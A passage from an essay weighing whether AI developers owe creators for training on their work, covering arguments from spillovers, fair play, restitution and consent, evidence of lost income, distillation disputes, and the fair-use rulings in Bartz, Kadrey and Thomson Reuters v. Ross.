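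Nothing that Cohen, Sen and Nozick say about contribution refutes such a claim, because it assumes nothing about who produced how much. It would be the same whether the developer had supplied 5 percent of the inputs or 95 percent. But it drops the slogan's number, which is the main reason for thinking that the debt is large. It also needs a different justification. People use each other's work without paying all the time, so anyone who wants payment for training has to explain why this use requires it.

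## Does benefiting from someone's work create a debt?

Kandpal and Raffel want developers to pay creators, but they also present an opposing view, with a good example of a benefit that nobody has to pay for. A software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make an employer's products much faster, and gets a promotion and a raise. The engineer would not have earned the extra money without the post, yet it would be unreasonable to say the engineer owes the blogger anything. By the same reasoning, perhaps a developer can train a model on public writing for free.

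According to step 4, nothing cancels creators' claim to payment. But the blogger in the example doesn't seem to have had a claim in the first place. Anyone who thinks developers should pay has to show that training a model differs from reading a blog in a way that creates a debt.

### How training differs from reading

The most obvious difference between a model's learning and a person's is scale. The novelist Robin Sloan, in *Is it okay?* (2025), rules out the comparison altogether, because no reader could answer requests from a million people at once, forever. But scale can't create a debt on its own. If one engineer owes the blogger nothing, a million engineers also owe nothing. Perhaps each of them owes something too small to bother about, such as a thank-you or a link, but it isn't obvious that a million of these small debts would add up to a debt of money.

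Scale matters when it changes what happens to other people. A fleet of trawlers can empty a lake that one person with a fishing rod would barely affect. Similarly, a blog post that teaches a thousand engineers may end up with no readers once a model passes on the same lesson to millions. The blogger's complaint would then be about losing readers, and a very popular human rival could cause the same loss.

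Developers also copy whole works into their datasets, which matters a great deal in copyright law. Morally, it is hard to see why a copy that no person reads should matter so much, and the engineer's browser also makes a copy to display the page. How the developer got the work seems more important. An engineer who learns Rust from a textbook normally buys it or borrows it from a library that bought it. If the engineer downloads a pirated copy, there is still nothing wrong with the learning, but the engineer owes somebody the price of a book. The human comparison therefore doesn't excuse developers that trained on pirated books. Paying for those books wouldn't cost them much, since two million books at $15 each would come to $30 million.

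Another difference is that a company owns the model, which helps us decide who would pay a debt, but not whether one exists. An engineer's knowledge stays with one person, whereas an AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model and charge for all of them. The developer keeps the earnings, so it is odd to think of the model as a student who got a free education. But the engineer's employer profits from the blog post too. It owns the faster software, may sell it for years, and owes the blogger no more than the engineer does.

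Competition with the author is more important. Suppose the engineer started a rival blog, rewrote each of the blogger's posts on the day it appeared, and took most of the readers. This might be legal, since copyright doesn't cover ideas, but the blogger would have a real grievance, because the engineer would depend on the blogger's work while making it unprofitable. An ordinary competitor, such as someone who learned Rust from the blog years ago and now writes about it, may also take readers away but doesn't depend on the blogger's next post.

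This difference applies to some creators much more than others. A chatbot that answers programming questions competes with a programming forum, but hardly at all with a parish newsletter.

Writers point to a further difference. In *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 creative writers in the United States and Canada, from professional novelists to poets and authors of fan fiction. Many described a "creative chain", in which each writer borrows from earlier ones and expects later ones to do the same. Borrowing within the chain needs no payment because nearly everyone who borrows also produces work that others can borrow from. The engineer, for instance, may write a helpful post one day. Developers could join the chain by, for example, publishing their research, but most of the leading ones forbid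 competitors to train on their models' answers.

### Benefits that cost nobody anything

The general case against a debt is that people benefit from each other's work all the time, and this is good. Lemley (2005), in *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding*, criticises the idea that creators should collect the full value that others get from their work. If someone plants beautiful flowers in a front garden, passers-by enjoy them, and the gardener has no right to charge them. A popular shop may bring customers to an obscure one next door, which owes it nothing. Economists call such benefits positive externalities, or spillovers.

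Lemley argues that markets can work without producers capturing these benefits, as long as producers earn enough to cover their costs and make a reasonable profit. In *Spillovers*, Lemley and Frischmann similarly argue that society needs to give people some incentive to innovate, but not all the benefits of their inventions.

Text is a particularly good candidate for free use because it is non-rival. Overgrazing can ruin a shared pasture, which is a reason for somebody to own it and limit access. Lemley points out that copying information cannot use it up and gives more people the chance to enjoy it. Preventing a use that leaves nobody worse off is a waste.

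This is a strong argument against paying for old text as an incentive. Someone who answered a forum question in 2012 evidently had enough reason to do so without any prospect of money from AI companies, and paying them now can't affect whether the answer was written. But there are other reasons to pay people. For example, a borrower should repay a loan even if the lender would have handed over the money without a promise of repayment.

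Lemley's argument is also weaker for future work. Lemley accepts that free riding is a problem when it leaves creators unable to cover their costs. If chatbots take most of a news site's readers, the site may not be able to pay reporters, and Lemley's test would then favour some protection. But any payment would be meant to fund more news, so its size would depend on what reporting costs, not on how much the old articles improved a model.

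The spillovers in Lemley's examples are also mostly incidental. Passers-by enjoy the flowers but don't charge others to see them. A closer case is the rooftops around Wrigley Field, the Chicago Cubs' baseball stadium, whose owners sold seats to people who wanted to watch the games from across the street. The Cubs sued in 2002, and most of the owners agreed in 2004 to pay the club 17 percent of their revenue. Watching from a roof didn't use up anything on the field, but some of those spectators might otherwise have bought tickets from the club. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the owners had owed anything.

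### Fair play

One philosophical argument for a debt is based on cooperation. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that when people limit their freedom to follow the rules of a joint project, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. John Rawls developed this into a principle of fair play in 1964, adding that people owe this only if the project is just and they have accepted its benefits. If the households on a lane take turns clearing the snow, a neighbour who drives out every morning but never shovels is taking advantage of the others, even without having promised to help.

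In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick objected to the idea that benefiting from someone's work creates a debt. Suppose your neighbours find a public address system and assign everyone, including you, a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories over it. You sometimes open your window and enjoy what you hear, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day, because other people can't put you in debt just by giving you things and then demanding something back.

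This is a good objection to some debts, but developers can't easily use it. The music came in through the window, whereas developers sent out crawlers to fetch the text. The philosopher A. John Simmons later distinguished between merely receiving a benefit and accepting it, and a company that downloads a website on purpose has surely accepted it.

It is less clear that the people whose work trained the models took part in a joint project. Wikipedia is one, because its editors follow common rules, often against their own preferences about an article, and rely on other editors to do the same. Some open-source software projects also qualify, because their licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code. But novelists don't follow a common scheme for producing novels, and most people who post online aren't restricting what they do for other people's benefit.

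Fair play also creates a different kind of debt from the one in the "last 5%" argument. The neighbour on the lane owes a morning's shovelling, not a share of the salary from the job they drive to. By the same reasoning, a developer that benefits from Wikipedia owes a contribution like everyone else's, such as correcting errors, helping to pay for the servers, or releasing a model that others can build on. The size of this contribution would depend on what the others put in, not on the developer's profits.

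### Reaping without sowing

American judges have sometimes argued for a debt by saying that people shouldn't reap where they haven't sown. The Supreme Court relied partly on this reasoning in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), when it stopped International News Service from copying its competitor's fresh reports and selling them to newspapers as its own. The Court did so even though copyright didn't cover the facts in the reports.

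Gordon (1992), in *On Owning Information*, writes that courts had become much more willing to grant rights like this, such as protection for the sound of a singer's voice. Gordon calls it a "voracious" notion that any beneficial product of human effort should bring its maker a reward that courts protect, but doesn't dismiss the courts' sense of injustice. An earlier draft of part of the article, Gordon (1991), *Toward a Third Approach*, suggests that their references to "unjust enrichment" may deserve to be taken seriously, as an analogy with the law of restitution.

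The law of restitution requires people to give back certain benefits that they have no right to keep. If a bank pays $1,000 into your account by mistake, you have to return it, even though you did nothing wrong. If a stranger washes your car while you are at work and leaves a bill, you normally owe nothing, because you had no chance to refuse. Training on someone's work falls between these cases. The developer chose to take the benefit, which the car's owner didn't do, but the creator hasn't lost what the developer gained, whereas the bank lost the $1,000.

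The farming metaphor obscures this last point. Harvesting a farmer's wheat leaves the farmer with none, but any number of people can use the same text. The Associated Press still had its news after International News Service copied it, but the copying threatened to leave it without customers, because newspapers could get the same reports from a company that hadn't paid to gather them. Gordon proposes a narrower legal wrong, "malcompetitive copying", which, as its name suggests, concerns harmful competition and not just benefiting from someone else's effort.

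So restitution brings us back to the engineer who rewrites a rival's blog every day. It is a good argument for paying a news agency when a chatbot answers questions with the agency's latest reports, but a weaker one for paying everyone whose work was in the training data.

### Exploitation when both sides gain

Someone can gain from an arrangement and still have reason to complain about it. Suppose a tug captain finds a yacht drifting towards rocks and offers to tow it to harbour for half its value. The yacht's owner is better off accepting, but most people would say the captain took unfair advantage. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer discusses such cases in *Exploitation* (1996) and calls them mutually advantageous exploitation.

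Many creators gain from AI. A programmer who spent years answering questions on a forum may now use a chatbot every day, and the chatbot may be better at programming because of that forum. On this view, the programmer's benefit doesn't settle whether the developer owes them anything, since the developer might still have kept too much of the gain.

However, if a developer may leave the forum out of its training data, it is strange that including it without paying the posters should be wrong. The posters get no money either way, and including the forum makes the chatbot slightly better for them. One answer is that the developer could also have used the posts and shared some of the gain. Keeping all of the gain may be unfair even if leaving the posts out would have been worse for everyone. This answer seems most convincing when the other side was too weak to ask for better terms, as individual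 creators usually are.

Some of the writers in the study by Gero and colleagues reasoned in roughly this way. Many distinguished between companies that could afford to pay and non-profit organisations. That distinction makes little sense for an ordinary debt, since a poor borrower owes as much as a rich one, but it makes sense as an objection to how powerful companies treat people. Professional writers were more likely to want payment whether or not the developer was making money.

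But exploitation normally involves a transaction, such as a job or a sale, and most creators never had one with a developer. They may instead object that developers used their work without asking.

### What people agreed to when they posted

Developers can answer that creators agreed to let people use their work when they put it online. Kandpal and Raffel describe the present system as one of implied consent, in which crawlers may collect a page unless the site's owner has opted out through its robots.txt file. This consent is weak, because a forum poster can't edit the forum's robots.txt, and someone who posted in 2012 had no reason to object to a kind of product that didn't exist. Even when owners do opt out, crawlers often collect their pages anyway. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, cite a report that 30 percent of web scrapes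 violate explicit robots.txt instructions.

Macpherson works for the advocacy group Public Knowledge and Tumadóttir for Creative Commons, and both organisations favour an open internet. The two writers describe open publishing as one side of a bargain in which creators and publishers supplied content, and platforms supplied acknowledgement and traffic. They say this bargain has broken down because AI companies' crawlers send back far fewer readers for each page they collect.

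This bargain can mean something even though nobody signed it. A farmer who leaves eggs by the gate with a box for coins hasn't made an agreement with anyone in particular, but someone who takes the eggs without paying can't claim they were free because anyone could reach them. Text doesn't run out as eggs do, but people can still offer it openly and expect something in return.

People expected very different returns for their work. News sites wanted visitors who would see advertisements or subscribe. Many forum posters wanted credit, or the satisfaction of helping a stranger. Wikipedia's editors mostly wanted people to know things, and a chatbot that explains photosynthesis to a child does more or less what they hoped for, though it may not tell the child where the explanation came from. News sites therefore have a stronger complaint about the broken bargain than Wikipedia's editors do. The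 complaint also applies better to chatbots that fetch and summarise an article than to pretraining, because the summary replaces the visit.

Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who do not conclude that everyone should charge, worry that creators and publishers are defending themselves with blocks, lawsuits and licences that will make less of the web available to everybody. This might suit large developers and rightholders but shut out everyone else, including people with the most beneficial uses for the material.

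The interviews by Gero and colleagues give some idea of what writers would agree to. The researchers looked for a mix of genres, incomes and attitudes to AI, and found participants partly through their own contacts, so the results show how writers reason but can't be used to estimate how common each view is. Several were ambivalent or positive about training because they believed information should be freely available. A professional novelist who had never used a chatbot was thrilled to have influenced how the machine "thinks". A poet said they would have been much more interested in opting in if someone had explained what the model was for. But a romance novelist compared training to the sale of foreign rights, which a publisher has to negotiate with the author.

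All 33 writers in Gero and colleagues' study felt that they lacked control over what happened to their work, and many wanted respect, which could mean credit, payment or simply being asked. One journalist didn't want a cheque for 23 cents, even if that was what the work was worth. Paying that amount might settle a debt of the same size, but it wouldn't do much for someone who objects that the company never asked. Gero and colleagues also cite an Authors Guild survey of 2,400 members, in which nearly all opposed training without permission. Those members might have objected just as strongly if they had been paid without being asked.

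Consent isn't always necessary, since a critic can quote a novel without asking. Sloan thinks a model's purpose can justify using nearly everything people have written. He attributes close to 90 percent of a model's value to that writing, though he would accept 50, but he doesn't conclude that developers must pay 90 percent of their income. He thinks training a model was wrong if its main use is to crowd out human writing, and fine if it helps to cure diseases. He considers image generators probably not okay and general-purpose models like Claude probably okay.

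A good purpose can excuse taking something without cancelling the debt. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker did nothing wrong, all things considered, but still ought to pay for the furniture. A developer that cures a disease might similarly owe something to the people whose work it used without asking. The comparison is imperfect, since the cabin's owner has lost furniture, while a medical researcher whose papers helped train the model still has the papers.

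### Paying for lost income

Paying people for a benefit they provided is different from compensating them for a loss, and the two payments would often go to different people. One poet told Gero and colleagues that they had made $20 from poetry in their lifetime. If those poems are in the training data, the developer has benefited from them, but the poet has almost no income to lose. A commercial translator whose work was never in the training data might lose half of her commissions to the model. Under the "last 5%" argument, the developer would pay the poet but not the translator.

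There is some good evidence that creators have lost work. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) examined job postings on a large freelancing website. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding jobs that were easy to automate had fallen by 21 percent relative to jobs that depended more on manual skills. Image generators led to a 17 percent fall in postings for image creation. Comparing types of job makes a general slump a less likely explanation. But the study measured postings rather than earnings, and the automatable jobs that remained were more complex and paid more. It also covers early models, which were much less capable than those of 2026.

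Evidence about books is weaker. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain in 2025, and 39 percent said that generative AI had already reduced their income. Worried novelists may have been more likely to answer, and authors can't easily tell why a book sold badly. Few of the writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed expected to lose income themselves, although one romance novelist had asked her financial adviser how soon she could retire. Those interviews predate Collett's survey, and many participants thought that the models of the time wrote too poorly to compete.

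The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 percent of visits to Google results pages without an AI summary and in 8 percent of visits to pages with one. The summaries might not account for the whole difference, because Google may show them mainly for searches that wouldn't have led to a click anyway. A publisher that loses visitors to AI summaries loses advertising income, whether or not Google trained a model on its articles.

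Even a large loss doesn't establish a debt by itself. Typists lost their jobs to word processors, and software companies didn't have to compensate them. Creators would reply that no typist's work went into the word processor, whereas an illustrator may lose commissions to a model trained on her drawings. Losing work to a model and having helped train it does seem worse than either alone. Workers asked to train their replacements at least get their wages while they do it.

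But any one illustrator would find this reply difficult to use. If the developer had left out her drawings, the model would have been practically the same and she would have lost the same commissions. Still, illustrators as a group may have lost a great deal of work because the model was trained on their drawings. That suggests a remedy for the profession instead of payments to its members. One novelist and journalist in the study by Gero and colleagues, as perhaps one of a million authors, didn't think AI companies owed any individual much, but thought the moral thing to do would be to offset the disruption, perhaps through grants or a tax.

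### When competitors learn from the developers

AI developers now complain about competitors who distil their models by training on the models' answers, much as the developers themselves trained on other people's writing. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

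Anthropic later accused Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators, of using nearly 25,000 such accounts for tens of millions of exchanges, according to Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work*. News of the letter came out on the same day that the publishers of almost 400 local newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on their articles. In September 2026, three American security agencies also accused six Chinese companies by name and, as CyberScoop reported, called distillation the core of their AI strategy. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

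Many people found developers' complaints about distillation hypocritical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, quotes a Reddit user's reaction, "How the turn tables". Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, had already pointed out that the stronger developers make their case for a right to train on copyrighted work, the weaker their case against distillation becomes. Comparing training to human reading also works against them. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* likens distillation to a student who attends a professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and later builds a shorter course from them. It is hard to see why such a comparison would justify training on a blog but not on Claude's outputs.

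Developers can reply that distillers broke a contract. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, notes that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to develop competing products, including by training models. Customers accept those terms, while someone who reads a public blog usually accepts nothing. The difference is real, but developers may not have respected other people's terms either. EPIC's *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* says that some of OpenAI's data collection directly violated other companies' terms of service. Counting a refusal only when it comes in a contract that customers have to accept would also favor developers, because few bloggers have such a contract and a robots.txt file is often the best that a website can do.

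The fake accounts are a better ground for complaint, because lying about who you are is wrong whether or not distillation is. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that governments should concentrate on fraudulent access, because distillation itself isn't theft. Distillers don't take the model's weights or code, and copyright doesn't normally protect what a model writes. A developer that obtained all its own training data honestly could consistently object to the fraud, though one that used pirated books would be in a more awkward position. The objection wouldn't apply to a competitor that signed up under its own name.

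Developers can also say that a distilled model competes directly with the original, whereas a chatbot doesn't replace a novel. This seemed the most important difference between the engineer and a developer, so it deserves some weight here too. It would justify treating distillation more strictly than training on novels or old diaries. But developers couldn't use it against illustrators, programming forums or publishers of reference works, whose customers can now get a substitute from the company that used their work. If Anthropic can complain about MiniMax because of direct competition, these creators can complain about developers for the same reason.

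The value that distillers take may come mainly from the developer's own post-training rather than the text it collected. Stratechery's Ben Thompson thinks distillation has helped Chinese companies most with post-training, because they can use a leading model as a teacher instead of building practice tasks from scratch. If so, the developer is asking for a return on its effort, and creators made an effort too. *Distilling the arguments down* raises the possibility that distillers also extract, at least in part, the value of the copyrighted works that went into the model.

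Being inconsistent doesn't make developers wrong about training. They could stop objecting to distillation and still defend free training, and some already seem relaxed about distillation. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson proposes that the United States make this the law by declaring the collection of training data fair use and barring terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed the proposal in July as an answer to the hypocrisy. It also fits the principle of fair play quite well, because developers could keep learning from everyone as long as others could learn from them.

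Creators would benefit mainly as users, through cheaper models and a wider choice of them. An illustrator who has lost commissions would get nothing from Thompson's law, and she might lose a few more because the law would make good image generators easier to build.

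## What copyright courts have decided about training

American judges are already deciding, case by case, whether copying a work to train a model is fair use. Thompson's law would settle the question by statute. The answer bears on step 4 of the argument, that nothing cancels a creator's claim to payment. Two judges in San Francisco ruled mostly for developers in June 2025, and an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against a developer in September 2026.

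### The four factors

Fair use is a defence, so the company that did the copying has to show that its use was fair. Congress listed four factors for judges to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

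Under the first factor, judges mostly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character and doesn't just replace the original. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use even though the group sold it. Under the second factor, the nature of the original work, novels get more protection than factual works. The fourth factor, the effect on the market for the original, usually matters most. Judges weigh the factors together rather than tallying them, and they can also consider other things, such as benefits to the public.

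None of the factors concerns who supplied most of the value of the new product. The third concerns how much of the original the defendant took, while the "last 5%" argument is about how much of the new product came from the original, which rarely affects the outcome. In 1936 the appeals judge Learned Hand remarked that a plagiarist can't excuse the wrong by showing how much of his work he didn't steal. By the same reasoning, a developer that had supplied 95 percent of a model would be no safer than one that had supplied 5 percent.

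In a 1985 case, the Supreme Court considered what share of a magazine article had been copied from President Ford's unpublished memoirs. The copied passages came to about 300 words, or 13 percent of the article, and the Court took this as evidence of how valuable they were. It did not suggest using that percentage to calculate what the magazine owed Ford's publisher.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. After those downloads, the company spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

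On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on training and on collecting the books. He held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. This decision was easier because the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned. But building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them. Anthropic settled the claims about the pirated books for $1.5 billion.

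On Alsup's reading, an author whose book was used for training is owed at most the price of a copy. If the developer buys the copy second-hand, the author gets nothing, and the developer can train any number of models on the scan. This matches the earlier example of the engineer with a pirated textbook.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Judge Vince Chhabria decided the case against Meta two days later. He agreed that training was highly transformative, and Meta won. But he began his order by saying that training on protected work without permission will probably be illegal in most cases.

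The thirteen authors lost because of the arguments they chose. They said that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, but it could not produce enough text to matter. They also said that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, but Chhabria held that they had no right to those fees. He thought they might have won by arguing that Meta's models could flood the market with books that compete with their own, which he called market dilution. The authors had barely mentioned this and offered no evidence of it. The case was not a class action, so the ruling applies only to these thirteen people.

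The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Meta had taken its copies from pirate libraries too. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, Chhabria thought this was relevant to bad faith but did not "move the needle". Unlike Alsup, he didn't treat collecting the copies as a separate use.

Developers had warned that losing in court would stop the technology, a suggestion Chhabria called ridiculous. He reasoned that their products are expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, so if developers need protected works as badly as they say, "they will figure out a way" to pay for them. He also pointed out that a developer that loses on fair use usually has to buy a licence rather than stop.

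According to evidence in the case, Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. Meta expected $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025, so $100 million would have been 3 to 5 percent of that year's revenue. Over the following ten years, Meta expected between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion.

But Meta gave up on licensing because the rights were hard to obtain, not because of the price. Publishers' contracts generally left the right to license books for AI training with the authors, and no organisation could license on behalf of them all. Publishers that did have the right had it only for certain regions. Chhabria was confident that companies would find a way to pay. That is plausible for Meta, which had the money and a strong reason to set up such an organisation. It is less plausible for a university or a small company, which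 he was not writing about.

### Market dilution

Dilution occurs when authors lose sales to new works that compete with theirs without copying them, whereas copyright owners usually complain of losing sales to copies. Suppose 1,000 romance novelists share $50 million a year equally, and machine-made romances then take 30 percent of what readers spend. Each novelist's income falls from $50,000 to $35,000, although none of the new books contains a sentence from the old ones. On Chhabria's theory, the lost $15,000 can count against the developer under the fourth factor, because the developer copied novels to make the product that caused the loss.

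He expected dilution to vary by genre. A model that can write endless biographies would probably not hurt sales of Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but it would hurt sales of lesser-known books about Lyndon Johnson. Ordinary romance and spy novels seemed vulnerable to him, but *The Catcher in the Rye* did not. He wasn't sure about memoirs, since people read them because of who wrote them.

Alsup had dismissed the same complaint, comparing it to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an "explosion of competing works". Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren to write is nothing like creating a product that lets one person produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. His reply applies the previous section's argument about scale to authors' livelihoods.

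The Copyright Office had backed the dilution theory in its report on training a month before either ruling. It admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but thought the wording of the fourth factor, which mentions any effect on the market for a work, was broad enough to cover it. The Office expected training for research and analysis to be fair use more often than training commercial models whose output competes with the works they learned from, especially when the developer had obtained those works illegally.

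The Office released a pre-publication version of the report on 9 May 2025, and the White House dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. Critics objected that courts had always looked for harm caused by copying, and that nobody is entitled to protection from new books in the same genre. A human novelist who reads 200 romances and writes a better one also takes readers from the other authors, and copyright law has never given them a remedy. The critics argue that if dilution counts as harm, copyright would restrict the use of styles and plots that it was meant to leave free.

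That is a serious objection, but it partly misses Chhabria's point. Under his theory, novelists still can't sue a developer just for imitating their style. They have to show that the developer copied their books, and dilution affects only whether that copying was fair use. The human novelist presumably bought or borrowed the 200 romances rather than copying them, and so doesn't need a fair use defense.

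It is also hard to prove that the copying caused the dilution. In the romance example, the developer might have taken 20 percent of readers' spending even with a model trained only on old and licensed fiction. Copying the living novelists' books without permission would then account for only the other 10 percentage points, or $5,000 per novelist. The experiments with openly licensed text described earlier are the kind of evidence a court would need, but they tested small models on exam questions and programming and didn't measure sales of fiction.

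Meta's point that any one book hardly affects a model doesn't help developers much on market dilution, because judges ask what would happen to the market if everybody were free to do the same sort of copying, rather than considering the defendant's copying of one book in isolation. Dilution is therefore one of the few issues in this dispute where the tiny effect of a single work doesn't weaken its author's position.

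### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Lawyers use Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, to find court decisions. Nobody owns the decisions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of the legal points, each linked to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival that would answer plain-English questions with passages from judges' opinions.

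Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo asked a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors based thousands of the questions on headnotes written by Westlaw's editors, and the "great" passages were mostly the ones the editors had linked to those headnotes.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left fair use to a jury. He then revised that decision and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes (Bibas, 2025). The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), this was the first decision by a US appeals court on copying for AI training.

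In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges found Westlaw's headnotes original enough to protect, because editors had to choose which points to summarise and how to word them. Ross used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

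Ross's best argument was that its software learned from the headnotes but never showed them to customers, who saw only public text. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But she considered the use minimally transformative at best, because both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law.

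Ross also cited older cases in which courts had allowed companies to copy software to make their own products work with it. Those companies had no other way to reach parts of the software that copyright didn't protect. But Ross could have written its own questions from about ten million free opinions, and used the headnotes because they were quicker. Brinsa quotes the court: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

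The second factor slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are largely factual. The third did not favour Ross because, although it had used only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, the court regarded each headnote as a complete work. The fourth favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

Set side by side, the three rulings look like this:

| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
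|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer copied | Books, both bought and pirated | Pirated books | Summaries of legal points |
| What it built | General-purpose language models | General-purpose language models | A legal search tool |
| Was training transformative? | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Market harm that counted | None | None, for lack of evidence | A direct substitute |
| Was training fair use? | Yes | Yes, as to thirteen authors | No |

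The outcomes don't match the size of each plaintiff's contribution. Thomson Reuters won against Ross even though it had supplied very little of the product by volume, since judges had written all the text that Ross's customers saw. Meta's staff called books the best resource they could think of, but the authors who sued Meta lost. Under the "last 5%" argument, those authors would seem to have had at least as good a claim as Thomson Reuters.

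### How far *Ross* reaches

The ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The main cases against OpenAI are in New York, and those against Anthropic and Meta were in California. Judges in both states can follow *Ross* if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to.

The facts were also unusually bad for Ross, the defendant. Its tool was not generative, meaning it wrote nothing of its own, and it competed with the service whose material Ross had copied. Brinsa adds that one Ross employee had posed as a solo lawyer to ask about a Westlaw account, and that another had used a student account. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

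*Ross* doesn't make it unlawful to train a chatbot on novels, but other judges may borrow its way of identifying the purpose of a use. Under that approach, the judge must compare what the finished product is for with what the original was for. A developer can't call its use transformative just because a machine learned from the copies and nobody read them.

Comparing purposes is simple for a legal search tool and much harder for a chatbot, which has no single purpose. A chatbot that learned from newspapers and tells people the news is closely comparable to Ross. But when the same chatbot learned from a spy novel and helps someone write a letter to their landlord, its purpose has almost nothing in common with the novel's. Alsup and Chhabria described the purpose of a language model broadly, as producing all sorts of text, so under their description training on nearly anything will look transformative.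 A judge who considered each use of the chatbot separately could reach a different answer for each group of creators, which would fit the moral argument about competition better than one answer for everybody.

The remark about ease could also hurt developers. At least for small models, the results from training on openly licensed text weaken any claim that a developer needed protected books because no free text would have taught its model as well. Developers can answer that judges don't require strict necessity when a use is highly transformative.

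Interested groups have read the ruling in opposite ways. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view that the court's fair use reasoning should worry generative AI defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court mainly over merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect a wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. There may well be only a few ways to summarise a legal rule in one sentence. If the critics are right, Ross copied nothing protected and fair use is irrelevant.

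The same appeals court had ruled more favorably on copying a few months earlier, in April 2026, when it refused to stop UpCodes from using copyrighted technical standards and found the use transformative (Robertson, 2026, *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*). UpCodes publishes building codes, which people need to read to obey the law. Together, the two decisions suggest that the court looks closely at the reason for each act of copying and has no general view about AI.

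### Do lost licence fees count as harm?

Authors can also claim lost licence fees under the fourth factor, since developers pay some publishers for training data, but this argument is circular. An author loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, the developer needed permission only if its use was not fair, and whether the use was fair depends partly on what the author lost. Any owner who sues over copying could say that the defendant should have bought a licence. If that always counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

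Courts faced this problem long before AI. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied articles from research journals. Publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy. The court recognised the danger of circularity, so it counted only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In 2006 the same court let a publisher print small pictures of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band, even though the posters' owner sold licences for such uses. The court found the use transformative and held that owners can't control a transformative market merely by offering to sell licences in it.

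Alsup and Chhabria both followed the second approach. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to it. Chhabria held that even if the market existed, authors were not "legally entitled to monopolize" it, as the U.S. Copyright Office's summary puts it. On this view, a judge must first decide whether training is transformative, and if it is, the lost fees don't count.

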